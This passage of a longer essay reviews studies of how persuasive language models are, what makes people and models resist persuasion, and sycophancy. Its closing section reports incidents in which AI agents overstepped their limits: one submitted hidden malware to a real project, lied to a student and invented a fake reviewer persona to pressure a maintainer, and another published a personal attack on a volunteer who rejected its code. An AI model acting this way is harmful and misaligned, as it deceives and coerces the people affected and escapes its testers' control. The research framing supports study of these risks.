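The largest experiments on AI persuasion provide the best evidence about choosing messages. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults either talked to one of 19 language models, which argued for positions on 707 political issues, or joined a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the effect is the difference in points between the treated and control groups afterwards.

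| Change to the persuader | Effect on persuasion, in points | What happened to accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | +1.6 | Larger models were more accurate when their further training was the same |
| Choosing the most promising of several replies (open models) | +2.3 | Share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 points |
| Further training on successful conversations (open models) | +0.3, not significant | Share of accurate claims rose by 4.9 points |
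| A prompt to argue with facts and evidence, instead of a basic prompt | +2.3 | Fell sharply in the most persuasive models |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | +3.5 | Share of accurate claims fell by 12.5 points |
| Information about the individual participant | +0.4 | Not reported separately |

The second row comes closest to isolating the choice of message. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how persuasive each possible reply would be, given the conversation so far. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies and the predictor picked one. The same model wrote the candidates with and without the predictor, so the gain came from choosing better among them. The predictor raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about six points to nine, level with the older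 GPT-4o. In commercial models the average gain was only 0.6 points, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter much. The predictor also took account of what the participant had said, so some of the gain may have come from adapting to the participant.

Model size mattered less than one might expect. The 1.6-point gain is an average, and size had no reliable effect among models that commercial developers had trained further in their own ways. The newer version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, though Hackenburg and colleagues believe both are considerably larger. The difference in persuasiveness between two versions of GPT-4o was greater than the gain the researchers predict from a hundredfold increase in computing power. A controller without the largest model can therefore make up much of the difference by training and prompting a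 smaller one well.

Personalisation had little effect, and no method added as much as one point. The models received participants' initial opinions and their reasons for them, and in some conditions also their age, education, party and other details. In MindGames, by contrast, o3's success depended on knowing the target, perhaps because MindGames assigns each target different values, so no single argument works on everyone. On real political issues, the same few facts may move most people, so a persuader would gain little from knowing whom it is talking to.

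The number of checkable factual claims a model made was the strongest predictor of how persuasive it was. Across the eight prompting strategies, the correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.76, and each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. Prompting the model to use facts worked best. Two strategies from political psychology did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could: moral reframing, which ties a position to the listener's own moral values, and deep canvassing, which starts by drawing out the listener's views.

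When the models made more claims, they also made more false ones. Overall, Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of the claims as accurate. When they prompted the newer GPT-4o to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. In one of the studies, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, a higher share than for GPT-3.5, which is over two years older. In the 500 conversations that the researchers expected to be most persuasive, the models moved opinions by 15.9 points and made 22 claims on average, of which 30% were inaccurate.

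The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make information up, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. Conditions with more false claims weren't more persuasive either, once the researchers allowed for the total number of claims. The false claims more likely appear because a model pushed to produce many facts runs out of true ones.

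### Adapting to replies

Conversation persuades people much better than a single message. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with GPT-4o moved opinions 41% more than a 200-word argument from the same model, and conversations with GPT-4.5 moved them 52% more. The models' ability to answer objections might explain the difference, but so might the length of the conversations. They lasted seven turns on average, so they contained far more material and held people's attention for longer.

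An experimenter could separate these explanations by showing some participants the messages that a model had written for somebody else. These participants would get the same amount of argument in the same number of turns, but the messages wouldn't respond to what they said. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't include this comparison, or one that varied only how far ahead a model planned, so their experiments don't show whether improving either ability alone would help a controller persuade people. The poor results for deep canvassing suggest that listening first isn't always worth the turns it takes, at least for these models.

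Training can also improve a controller's overall skill. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) reports that small models became significantly more persuasive through reinforcement learning, in which a program practises and receives rewards for success. The models practised in environments that used records of people persuading one another. They might have improved at any of the four parts.

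### Language models against expert persuaders

If the number of facts matters so much, a language model has an advantage over a person typing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured that advantage in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten British policy proposals with a person or a language model, without being told which. The control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political. A typical persuasive conversation had six turns and lasted 14 minutes.

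| Persuaders | Preparation | Shift in opinion beyond the control group, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen online workers | None | 4.7 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | About 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | The issues, a week in advance | 6.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
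| Language models | A prompt to argue with information | About 13 |

The best human persuaders in each expert group won up to £1,000, and the debaters also earned more for each conversation the closer they came to the models' results. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also voted on which proposals everyone would argue for. The median canvasser had already had about 10,000 conversations. Even so, the best individual estimate among the workers and debaters was four points below the models' average.

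If we provisionally treat the models' result as the most any controller could achieve, the debaters had a skill of about 0.64 before coaching and the random workers about 0.36.

Coaching gave the debaters a chance to learn from the models that had beaten them. They could practise against a model, see how far each of their conversations had shifted the other person's opinion, and read what the model would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their results improved by only one point, which wasn't statistically significant. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared debaters and models within the same experiment, the models led by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after it.

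Models normally wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, whereas coached debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held some models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, those models lost their lead and were exactly as persuasive as the debaters. The restricted models made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the different groups of people and models, the number of claims predicted almost 90% of the variation in persuasion. The number of accurate claims was a worse predictor.

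Slowing a model also makes its messages shorter and more human-like, so the experiment doesn't prove that models succeed because of the number of claims they make. There is less evidence that they succeed by sounding more certain. The models used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders, and allowing for this difference didn't reduce the models' lead.

Whether speed counts as skill depends on how we define the channel. If the channel is a chat window that accepts messages of any length, writing 300 relevant words in a second is part of a controller's skill. If it carries only 50 words every 90 seconds, the best debaters and the models are equally skilful. None of the four parts of skill covers this difference in speed, since a persuader that can send six arguments has less need to know which one will move the target.

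### Why a meta-analysis found no difference

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, December 2025) combined the seven studies it found that directly compared models with people, covering 17,422 participants and 12 comparisons. On average, models were more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically nothing, and the true average could plausibly have favoured either side slightly.

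An average of zero can include large differences in particular conditions. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that about three quarters of the variation between the results was real rather than due to chance, so models were probably ahead in some settings and behind in others. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), one of the seven studies, found a clear lead for the model. People answered ten two-choice quiz questions while a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid for succeeding, argued for one answer to each.

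The quiz is an unusually good test of control in Dennett's sense, because chance decided whether the persuader had to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Someone who ignored the persuader would give the answer the persuader argued for about half the time. People gave it 67.5% of the time with Claude, about 17.5 points above that baseline, and 59.9% of the time with a human persuader, about 10 points above it. If we treat all the questions alike, this works out at roughly 0.11 bits per question for Claude and 0.04 for the human persuaders, out of a possible one bit. Claude was clearly the better controller, but neither had much control. People working alone got 70% of the questions right, compared with 82% when Claude argued for the right answers and 55% when it argued for the wrong ones.

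The studies in the meta-analysis differ from the contest with experts in four main ways, one of which is the age of the models. Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching for studies in May 2025, and five of their 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. The contest used much newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The choice of model can matter even within the same period. When Liu and colleagues repeated their quiz with DeepSeek v3, its overall lead over the human persuaders wasn't significant.

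The human comparison group can't explain the discrepancy, because the newer experiments used expert debaters, who should be harder to beat than the writers and online workers in most earlier studies. Against random workers, the models in the newer experiments led by more than eight points.

The format is probably the most important difference. Seven of the 12 comparisons in the meta-analysis used a single written message of under 500 words, which gives a fast writer no advantage over a slow one. If models win mainly by supplying more information in the same time, these studies should show a rough tie, like the one Hackenburg and colleagues found when they slowed the models down. In the meta-analysis, format made no significant difference by itself, but models did better in dialogue than in single messages once the analysis allowed for topic and model. Hölbling and colleagues warn against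 relying on this result because they fitted several factors to only 12 comparisons. The same analysis makes GPT-3 look better than GPT-4, which is hard to believe.

Topic may matter too. Four of the 12 comparisons concerned health, and in some of these the messages were stories. Hölbling and colleagues suggest that models do better where facts and logic count, and worse where an audience wants emotion or personal experience. The newer experiments favoured the models' strengths because they used policy questions and told the models to argue with information. But human persuaders were no more persuasive in conversations where they relied mainly on stories, values or listening than in those where they relied mainly on facts. The models also outperformed people on all ten policies, by between 3.0 and 9.6 points.

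The evidence suggests that recent models are more persuasive than people in long, text-based arguments about policy. It doesn't show that they write better short messages, and we can't tell from it how they would do face to face or compared with someone the target already knows and trusts.

### Persuasion that nobody asked for

The models in these experiments had instructions to persuade, but most people who use a chatbot want information or advice. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, tested whether models use persuasive techniques without being told to. They took questions from 40 Reddit posts about marketing, politics, mental health and general explanations, and simulated 6,000 conversations with five models. Another model played the user, in one of 15 styles that ranged from asking for facts to arguing or venting. The five models had instructions to be persuasive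 in only one of two conditions. A language model labelled the techniques in each reply.

All but three of the models' 7,657 unprompted replies contained at least one technique. The most common was an appeal to logic, which appeared in 69% of replies. Framing, which means presenting information in a way that favours one view, came second at 34%. Of 372 popular Reddit comments on the same posts, 63% contained a technique. The commenters appealed to logic much less often than the models and relied more on negative emotions and personal testimony. They also occasionally used threats, which the models never did.

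These figures describe how models write, not whether anyone changed their mind. The definition of a technique is also very broad. It includes appeals to logic, which a model can hardly avoid in a good answer, because people who ask for an explanation usually want reasons. If the model isn't trying to bring about a particular outcome, its advice is influence rather than control.

When Poungpeth and colleagues told the models to persuade, their use of framing rose by 18 percentage points, and the share of replies encouraging users to reflect for themselves fell from about 21% to 4%. A change like this could help reveal that a chatbot has an undisclosed goal. The models also adapted their techniques to the topic, using far more encouragement in conversations about mental health, but they adapted little to the user's style of reply.

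### Changing an opinion and changing an action

A controller usually wants the target to do something, and agreement may not be enough. B might accept that Monday is the best day and still not book it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt et al., 2026) tested both agreement and action in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Language models tried to get people to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and submitted the form.

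Conversations of about seven minutes with an AI raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. But the versions of the persuader that changed opinions most weren't the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies. Prompting the model to give information about the issue was among the best strategies for increasing support for a petition and the worst for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. A strategy that let the model combine all the others raised signing the most, by 23.7 points.

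These correlations are less decisive than they look. With 15 and eight data points, even a moderate correlation could easily be missed, and the eight strategies had fairly similar effects on signing, which left little variation to correlate with. The stronger evidence is that opinions changed mostly among participants who hadn't supported the petition, whereas signing rose mostly among those who already had. A supporter who hasn't got round to signing may only need a prompt, rather than the information that can win over an opponent.

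The most informative persuader therefore doesn't always prompt the most action. Models can still prompt more action than professionals, however. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a non-political chat, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence.

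Claude's instructions were to explain what a donation would achieve, which is more practical information than facts about an issue. Participants also rated Claude above the canvassers for getting them to plan a donation and for building up their commitment in small steps. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't repeat the experiment with a slowed-down model, so we don't know whether speed explains this lead too. Giving away part of a £1 bonus is a small sacrifice, and the result may not carry over to larger donations or to votes.

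### How long the effects last

A change of opinion is of limited use to a controller if it fades before the target acts. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o on participants' opinions remained a month later. If the effect had kept fading at that rate, only about 1% would have been left after five months.

The follow-up to the contest with experts suggests that persuasive effects fade more slowly as time passes. In September 2026, between five and ten months after their conversations, 2,782 participants rated their opinions again. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, or 14% of the original. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The models were still ahead, but by only 1.5 points. About four and a half months after the conversations in the donation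 experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants another £1 to keep or give away. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on this second decision.

Timing therefore matters a great deal. A controller who needs a signature or a donation can ask for it at the end of the conversation, when the effect is greatest. A controller who needs a vote in six months will probably have to come back, and nobody knows whether repeated conversations would strengthen the effect or only renew it. In the quiz, the models became less persuasive with repetition. Claude began about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders, but people followed its advice slightly less with each new question, mainly when it argued for wrong answers. The human persuaders did as well at the end as at the beginning.

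## What makes a target susceptible or resistant

The same message can persuade one person and leave another unmoved. In the 1960s, the psychologist William McGuire explained part of this difference by dividing persuasion into two steps. The target has to receive the message, by paying attention to it and understanding it, and then yield to it. Chaiken (1980) notes that much persuasion research assumed that speakers, messages and audiences affect opinions only through these steps.

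If both steps are necessary, the chance of success is their product:

$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{reception}) \times P(\text{yielding} \mid \text{reception})$

McGuire saw that one trait can affect reception and yielding in opposite ways. Suppose a target's ability to follow an argument is a, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose also that reception equals a and yielding equals 1 − a, because more able people also notice more flaws in what they hear. Success is the product, a(1 − a), which is 0.09 at a = 0.1, 0.25 at a = 0.5 and 0.09 at a = 0.9. People in the middle are the easiest to persuade, because the weakest reasoners mostly miss the message and the strongest mostly reject it.

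Now suppose the argument has two parts and the target has to follow both. Reception becomes a² and success becomes a²(1 − a). The slope of this curve is 2a − 3a², which is zero at a = 2/3, so the most susceptible person is now above the middle of the scale.

| Message | Reception | Success at a = 0.1 | Success at a = 0.5 | Success at a = 0.9 | Most susceptible ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone can follow it | 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 |
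| Easy | √a | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.09 | 1/3 |
| Ordinary | a | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 1/2 |
| Hard | a² | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 2/3 |

Cleverness therefore doesn't necessarily protect a target. The hard message is nine times as likely to work on someone with an ability of 0.9 as on someone with an ability of 0.1. A fraud that depends on a complicated story about offshore tax fails on people who can't follow the story but deceives some of those who can.

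Psychologists have found the predicted hump for at least one trait. *Self-Esteem and Intelligence Affect Influenceability* (Rhodes and Wood, 1992) combined earlier studies and found that people with moderate self-esteem were easier to influence than people with low or high self-esteem. Intelligence, which fits the example more closely, seems to follow a different pattern. Lumen Learning's textbook chapter *Attitudes and Persuasion* says that susceptibility falls as intelligence rises, probably because less intelligent people are less able to evaluate arguments critically.

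A downward slope also fits the model if the messages in those studies were easy to follow. But this flexibility is a weakness, because the model can predict a rise, a fall or a hump depending on how difficult the messages are assumed to be. A fair test therefore has to measure how much each person understood. Chaiken's work raises another problem for the model, which is that people often rely on simple rules, such as trusting experts, and can then accept a conclusion without following the argument for it.

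The example also assumes that more capable people yield less to every message, which makes sense only if the message is false. If A truthfully tells B that the only large room is free on Monday, a more capable B can confirm this and has more reason to agree. Suppose a discerning target accepts 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, while a stubborn target accepts 5% of both. The stubborn target is harder to mislead, but it also rejects 95% of true claims, including those that would correct its mistakes.

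### Checking sources and claims

Dan Sperber and colleagues argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010) that people have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from others. Their evolutionary argument is that listening is worthwhile only if it benefits listeners on average. If speakers could mislead them at will, listeners would eventually stop paying attention, and speakers would then gain nothing by speaking. Since people still speak and listen, listeners must have some way to filter what they hear.

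In this filtering, a listener considers whether the speaker is competent and means well, and whether the claim fits what the listener already believes. If a trusted speaker says something that conflicts with those beliefs, the listener has to give up some of the trust or some of the beliefs. Arguments help here because a listener can check them without trusting the speaker.

Children seem to learn to favor accurate speakers before they learn to guard against deceit. When three- and four-year-olds hear one adult name familiar objects correctly and another name them incorrectly, many prefer to learn new words from the accurate adult. In an experiment by Vikram Jaswal and colleagues, an adult repeatedly told three-year-olds that a sticker was under one cup when it was under another. The children kept believing her, although other three-year-olds learned to ignore an arrow that misled them just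 as often.

Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, goes further in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), arguing that people are much less gullible than most commentators suppose, and that they go wrong more often by rejecting good information than by accepting bad information. For example, people who receive advice usually give their own first opinion more weight than a stranger's, even if the stranger is just as well informed.

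Mercier also points to the poor record of mass persuasion. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments on American election campaigns and concluded that, in general elections, the best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on people's choice of candidate is zero. Research on Nazi radio broadcasts suggests that they increased antisemitism where it was already common and backfired where it wasn't. In cases like these, propaganda appears to work mainly by telling people things they are already inclined to believe.

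The psychologist Daniel Gilbert had argued nearly the opposite, that people automatically believe whatever they understand and need extra effort to reject it. In one of his experiments, participants read statements about the meanings of invented words and then learned whether each statement was true. When distracted at that moment, they tended to remember false statements as true. Mercier replies that participants had no background knowledge to check such statements against and no reason to care about them. Later experiments used statements that would tell people something useful if they were false, and the effect disappeared.

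Other findings are harder for Mercier to explain. Repeating a statement makes people more likely to believe it, even when they know enough to recognise it as false. People are also poor at detecting lies from a speaker's behaviour: they are right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Mercier can accept this result, since he thinks vigilance depends much more on plausibility and track record than on behaviour. But neither helps a listener detect a plausible lie from a stranger.

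The AI persuasion experiments in the last section offer evidence for both sides. Participants responded to information, as Mercier would expect, but they apparently didn't filter out the false claims, perhaps because they could check very little during the conversation. Mercier's case seems strongest when a message contradicts something people know or when they would lose a lot by acting on it, and weakest when they can't check the message. Obedience to an accepted authority is a separate weakness, because it doesn't require the target to believe anything false.

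### Recognising an attempt and practising against it

A target can also resist influence by noticing the attempt, but this takes attention. In experiments by Margaret Campbell and Amna Kirmani, people who watched a shop assistant flatter a customer often suspected an ulterior motive, whereas people who were busy playing the customer were less likely to. A controller can therefore weaken this defence by keeping the target occupied.

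Warning people about a persuasive appeal can make them resist it, but it can also move them towards it before they hear it. Wood and Quinn (2003) explain in *Forewarned and forearmed* that the effect depends on what the warning motivates people to protect. Those who want to protect their existing opinion may resist. But people who expect a very persuasive appeal may move towards it before hearing it, because it is less embarrassing to have agreed all along than to give in. People who want to seem open-minded may also adopt a more moderate position beforehand.

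Training can make people more selective about what persuades them. Brad Sagarin and colleagues taught students to distinguish adverts that featured real experts from adverts that featured fake ones, such as actors posing as experts. Afterwards the students found the adverts with fake experts less persuasive and those with real experts more persuasive. The training worked best when the researchers first showed the students that a misleading advert had just fooled them. People who think that only others fall for such tricks have little reason to practise spotting them.

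McGuire proposed a different kind of preparation, which he called inoculation because it resembles a vaccine. The target first encounters a weakened version of an argument together with a refutation, and can then better resist the full version. In 1961, he and Demetrios Papageorgis tested this on beliefs that students had probably never heard anyone question, such as the value of brushing one's teeth after every meal. An essay attacking these beliefs reduced average agreement from about 13 to 7 on a 15-point scale. Reading supporting arguments beforehand barely helped. Among students who had first read a few attacks with refutations, agreement fell only to about 10.

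These beliefs were especially vulnerable because the students had never had to defend them, but inoculation also works on more familiar topics. A meta-analysis by John Banas and Stephen Rains (2010) found that inoculated people resisted persuasion better than people with no preparation, by an average of 0.43 standard deviations. Newer versions teach people about techniques instead of particular arguments. In the game *Bad News*, players run a fake news outlet and learn to exploit fear and impersonate experts. Afterwards, they generally rate misleading headlines as less reliable.

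Such a result could come from better judgement or from general suspicion. Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham (2023) reanalysed data from inoculation games and found that players had become more likely to call any headline false, including true ones, without getting better at telling the two apart. Almog Simchon and colleagues, who include one of the designers of *Bad News*, found the opposite in a 2025 meta-analysis of 33 experiments. Inoculation made people better at telling true from false without making them more suspicious in general. Tests of resistance should include true messages as well as false ones, so that researchers can distinguish better judgement from general suspicion.

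### Language models under sustained persuasion

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, gave six language models 1,236 yes-or-no questions about general facts, medical research and whether posts were hateful. Each model then received up to four messages, written by GPT-4o, arguing for the wrong answer. After every message, the researchers asked the question again outside the conversation and read the answer from the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no". A model that rejected an argument but then gave the wrong answer therefore counted as having changed.

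The robustness score is the percentage of questions on which a model did not switch from the right answer to the wrong one. GPT-4o-mini averaged 71.7%, while the smallest model, Llama 3.2-3B, averaged 3.5%. A model that answered at random would score about 6%, its chance of keeping the right answer through four checks. But only about half of its changes would come right after the first message, compared with 82.5% for Llama 3.2-3B, so Llama was probably giving in to the messages rather than answering at random.

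Larger models were not always firmer. Qwen 2.5-7B had an average score of 49.3%, while its 72-billion-parameter version scored 32.5%. The two did about equally well on general facts, and most of the gap came from judgements about hateful posts. Huang and colleagues suggest that more extensive training may have made the larger model more agreeable. Medical questions were hardest or close to hardest for every model, with an average score of 18%.

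Asking the models to state their confidence with each answer made them easier to persuade in 12 of 18 combinations of model and subject. This was unexpected, because people who repeatedly express an attitude tend to hold it more firmly. The models' stated confidence usually fell step by step before they changed their answers, so a drop could serve as a warning.

Huang and colleagues then tried two defences on questions that had tripped models up before. They either told a model to keep correct answers when it met persuasive arguments, or trained it on 400 of its past failures:

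| Model | Robustness without a defence | With an instruction to resist | After training to resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 35.7% | 72.1% | 79.3% |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 33.1% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 39.2% | 41.8% | 41.4% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 13.1% | 39.2% | 13.7% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 9.1% | 24.5% | 11.5% |

A one-sentence instruction achieved most of what training did, and worked better than training for three of the six models. All six models date from 2024, so newer ones may respond differently. The score also counts only switches from right to wrong answers, so a model that never changed an answer would get 100%.

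### When current models give way

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to abandon a correct answer, or endorse a position, because the user pushes for it. One likely cause is that developers train models on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, with extended reasoning switched off. A scripted user asked a question and then pushed one answer three times. If the question had a right answer, the user always pushed a wrong one.

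| Type of question | What could stop the model from agreeing | Share of conversations in which it adopted the user's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Established fact | Recalling the fact | 1.3% |
| Logic puzzle, one clue refutes the user | A quick check | 6.4% |
| Logic puzzle, 4 to 16 clues needed | A long chain of reasoning | 29.7% |
| Quantity nobody knows | Training to be truthful | 8.0% |
| Disputed policy | Training to be neutral | 13.1% |
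| Personal choice | No specific training | 77.0% |

The puzzles provide the clearest evidence that models yield more often when a claim is harder to check, because Yang and colleagues asked an easy and a hard question about the same set of clues. All eight models adopted the user's wrong answer more often on the hard question. They adopted it 48% of the time when refuting it took 12 or 16 clues.

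When these models gave way, most did not know the answer. On the hard puzzles, they gave way in 3.5% of conversations about puzzles they could reliably solve and 35.5% of conversations about puzzles they couldn't. Deferring can be sensible when a model can't solve the puzzle, since a rational target with no answer of its own needs little evidence to cross its threshold. A model guessing between four options improves its odds by copying a user who is right half the time, but the user in this experiment was never right.

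With reasoning at its maximum, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna solved nearly all of the hard puzzles for which they completed an answer, and neither adopted any wrong answers to reasoning problems. Reasoning made less difference when there was no answer to check, as with personal choices. Claude Sonnet 5 endorsed fewer of the choices that users pushed, but GPT-5.6 Luna still endorsed about 90%. Endorsing a personal choice isn't necessarily a fault, though, and may just show respect for it.

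The style of pressure hardly mattered. Plain repetition succeeded 15.0% of the time, appeals built on fallacies 12.9% and emotional appeals 13.2%. Models that ended up adopting the user's answer had usually done so after the first push. Results varied much more by model. Grok 4.3 endorsed the user's side of a disputed policy in 0.4% of conversations, while DeepSeek V4 Flash did so in 51.4%.

The low figure for facts doesn't prove that current models would resist the kind of persuasion that Huang and colleagues used, because a model might resist insistence and still accept a well-made false argument. In Yang and colleagues' study, the user insisted but gave no evidence, and at most added a fallacy or an emotional appeal. In Huang and colleagues' study, GPT-4o wrote whole arguments, some with invented statistics.

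### Resisting errors without refusing corrections

Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured both effects of pushing back. Four small open models answered multiple-choice questions, and a user then said that the answer seemed wrong and asked whether the model was sure. Let a be the model's initial accuracy, k the share of right answers it abandons and c the share of wrong answers it corrects. The change in accuracy is

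$\Delta = (1 - a)c - ak$

Qwen3-4B initially answered 660 of every 1,000 questions correctly. When challenged and given room for a long reply, it abandoned about 90 of those right answers and corrected about 147 of the 340 wrong ones, which raised its accuracy by 5.7 percentage points. A test that counted only the abandoned answers would have made the challenge look harmful. A challenge improves accuracy whenever initial accuracy is below c/(c + k), where c is the share of wrong answers the model corrects and k is the share of right answers it abandons. For this model, that threshold was 76%.

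When Lee limited Qwen3-4B's replies to 96 tokens (roughly 70 words), the model corrected only 12% of its wrong answers instead of 43%, and the overall benefit disappeared. If a model can't work through the question again, its response depends mostly on how ready it is to change its answer in general.

Making a model less ready to give way also makes it less likely to correct its mistakes. Lee added a fixed pattern to Qwen3-4B's internal activity to stop it from giving way, and tested it without letting it reason. The share of right answers it abandoned fell from 6.1% to zero, but the share of wrong answers it corrected fell from 13.8% to 1.5%, and its accuracy didn't improve. Applying the pattern only when the first answer was probably right raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points, compared with the 6.9 points Lee would have gained by identifying the right answers perfectly. Selective resistance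 therefore depends on how well a model can tell when it is right.

Training a model only to resist persuasion can teach it to reject true corrections. If every training example rewards the model for keeping its answer, it can do perfectly in training by never changing its answer. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, demonstrated this and tried to fix it. They had two small models discuss trivia questions and generated several alternative replies at each turn. They scored each reply by whether it was right and how many right answers followed from it, then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies, some of which kept a right answer while others accepted a correction.

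| Model and training | Kept a right answer under pressure | Accepted a true correction |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, no extra training | 25.3% | 65.6% |
| Mistral-7B, resistance only | 64.7% | 22.4% |
| Mistral-7B, both | 53.0% | 59.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, no extra training | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, resistance only | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, both | 80.4% | 68.7% |

Resistance training made Llama-3.1-70B reject most true corrections and didn't help it keep right answers, perhaps because some of the trained versions refused to answer questions. Balanced training improved both abilities. Mistral-7B still faced a trade-off. After balanced training, it was somewhat worse at accepting corrections than before training, and worse at keeping right answers than after resistance training.

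Balanced training also made models work better in pairs. When Llama-3.1-70B without this training discussed trivia with a weaker model, the pair's accuracy depended heavily on which model spoke first, because the weaker model could lower the stronger one's accuracy. After balanced training, the stronger model usually improved the weaker one's accuracy, whichever spoke first.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could predict about 96% of one trained model's decisions from the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the proposed one. The model switched when the proposed answer seemed more likely, and the other speaker's apparent confidence made no significant difference. This is a version of Sperber's check on claims, without the check on sources. A controller could therefore still succeed with a falsehood that the model finds more plausible than the truth.

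More recent work confirms that firmness and openness to correction can vary separately. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) tested how models respond when their answers to questions about images are contradicted. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave way to false claims least often, but it was the least likely to accept a correction. Grok 4.6 was nearly as firm and accepted considerably more corrections. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) aims to reduce both sycophancy and stubbornness by steering which parts of the input a model attends to. In its test, a question comes with a user's unsupported claim, a passage of relevant information, or both. The model should ignore the claim but follow the information, even when it contradicts what the model learned in training.

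That rule suits a test in which the researchers supply the information. Outside a test, a controller can also supply false information, so the target has to judge a passage's source as well as its content.

### An agent with fake supporters

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported that an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted code containing hidden malware to a real open-source project during a cybersecurity exercise in July. The agent then used fake identities to press the project's maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept, to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

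According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, a computer science student noticed the malware first and posted a public warning. The agent replied through the account that had submitted the code, insisting that the change was harmless. It then created another account, through which it claimed to have reviewed the code independently and supported the change. The student began to doubt his conclusion, so he ran the code in an isolated environment, examined it with help from Claude, and confirmed that he had been right. The maintainer then closed the request for security reasons.

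The fake reviewer exploited the reasonable habit of treating agreement between two people as good evidence when each has examined something separately. Two accounts with one controller provide no more evidence than one account, but the student couldn't tell that the accounts belonged together. NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'* reports that he told Reuters he had thought the agent was human because it was clearly lying to him. Testing the code protected him because the result didn't depend on who vouched for it.

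One refusal doesn't show how often such attempts would fail. The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* reports that AISI found unauthorised actions in ten of the 122 runs it reviewed, which involved seven models. The conditions were also unusually permissive. AISI's *Incident Report* states that the agents had open internet access and that the testers had disabled some safety filters. AISI acknowledged that its own choices had partly enabled the behaviour.

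Maintainers can also decide in advance what they will refuse. The plotting library matplotlib had a policy that a human who understands any new code must be involved in submitting it, and in February 2026 a volunteer rejected an AI agent's code on those grounds. The agent responded with a public attack on his character. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026), he describes the attack as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. A policy like this saves maintainers from judging each agent's arguments, but it also makes them turn away good code that an agent submits alone.

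## How skill and susceptibility combine

An attempt at control can fail because the controller is unskilled, because the target is resistant, or because the two are badly matched. The simplest model leaves out the match. It gives each controller one score for skill, s, and each target one score for resistance, r, and predicts success from the difference:

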